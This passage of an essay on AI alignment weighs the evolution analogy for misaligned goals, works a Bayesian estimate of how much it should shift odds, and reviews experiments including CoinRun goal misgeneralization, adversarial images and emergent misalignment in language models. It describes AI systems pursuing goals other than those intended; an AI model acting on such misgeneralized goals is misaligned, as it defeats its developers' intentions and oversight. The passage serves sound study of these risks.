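In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect it to stand up to intense scrutiny. That level of confidence is about right. Humans prove that a process can select for one effect and produce intelligent creatures that pursue other things, even when those creatures know what they were selected for, so nobody can dismiss the same outcome in AI as impossible.

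Getting from there to a probability is much harder, as a calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that training usually gives a system the wrong goals or that it usually gives the system the right ones when the system can represent them. How much should the human case change those odds?

Our ancestors couldn't represent fitness, so we would expect people not to pursue it whether training usually goes wrong or usually goes right. Suppose the chance that people don't pursue fitness is 99% if training usually goes wrong and 95% if it usually goes right. Observing that they don't pursue it then raises the probability that training usually goes wrong from 50% to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.95), or about 51%.

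If an experiment found a failure in a network that could represent what its developers wanted, it would be much stronger evidence than the whole of human evolution. For illustration, if such a failure had a 90% chance on the pessimistic view and a 30% chance on the optimistic one, a single case would raise the probability of the pessimistic view from 50% to 75%.

Experiments so far have had mixed results. CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal, but slightly more varied training largely fixed this. *The Standard Analogy* mentions a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Researchers examined its internals and found that it had learned a real method for adding such numbers. Even the pessimist accepts that the shortest program for this arithmetic would probably work on numbers larger than any in training, but doubts that the same holds for human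 values.

Image recognisers also give reasons for both worry and hope. They can do well on ordinary photographs and still give absurd answers when someone alters a picture to fool them, which suggests that they don't rely on the same features we do. Training on such altered pictures makes them harder to fool. The pictures that still fool them tend to affect human perception too, so the networks seem to have become more like us in what they respond to.

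Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. This effect, called emergent misalignment, surprised researchers. A few recent rewards don't usually change a person's character that much, so developers who relied on human evolution to predict how AI would go wrong could easily have missed it.
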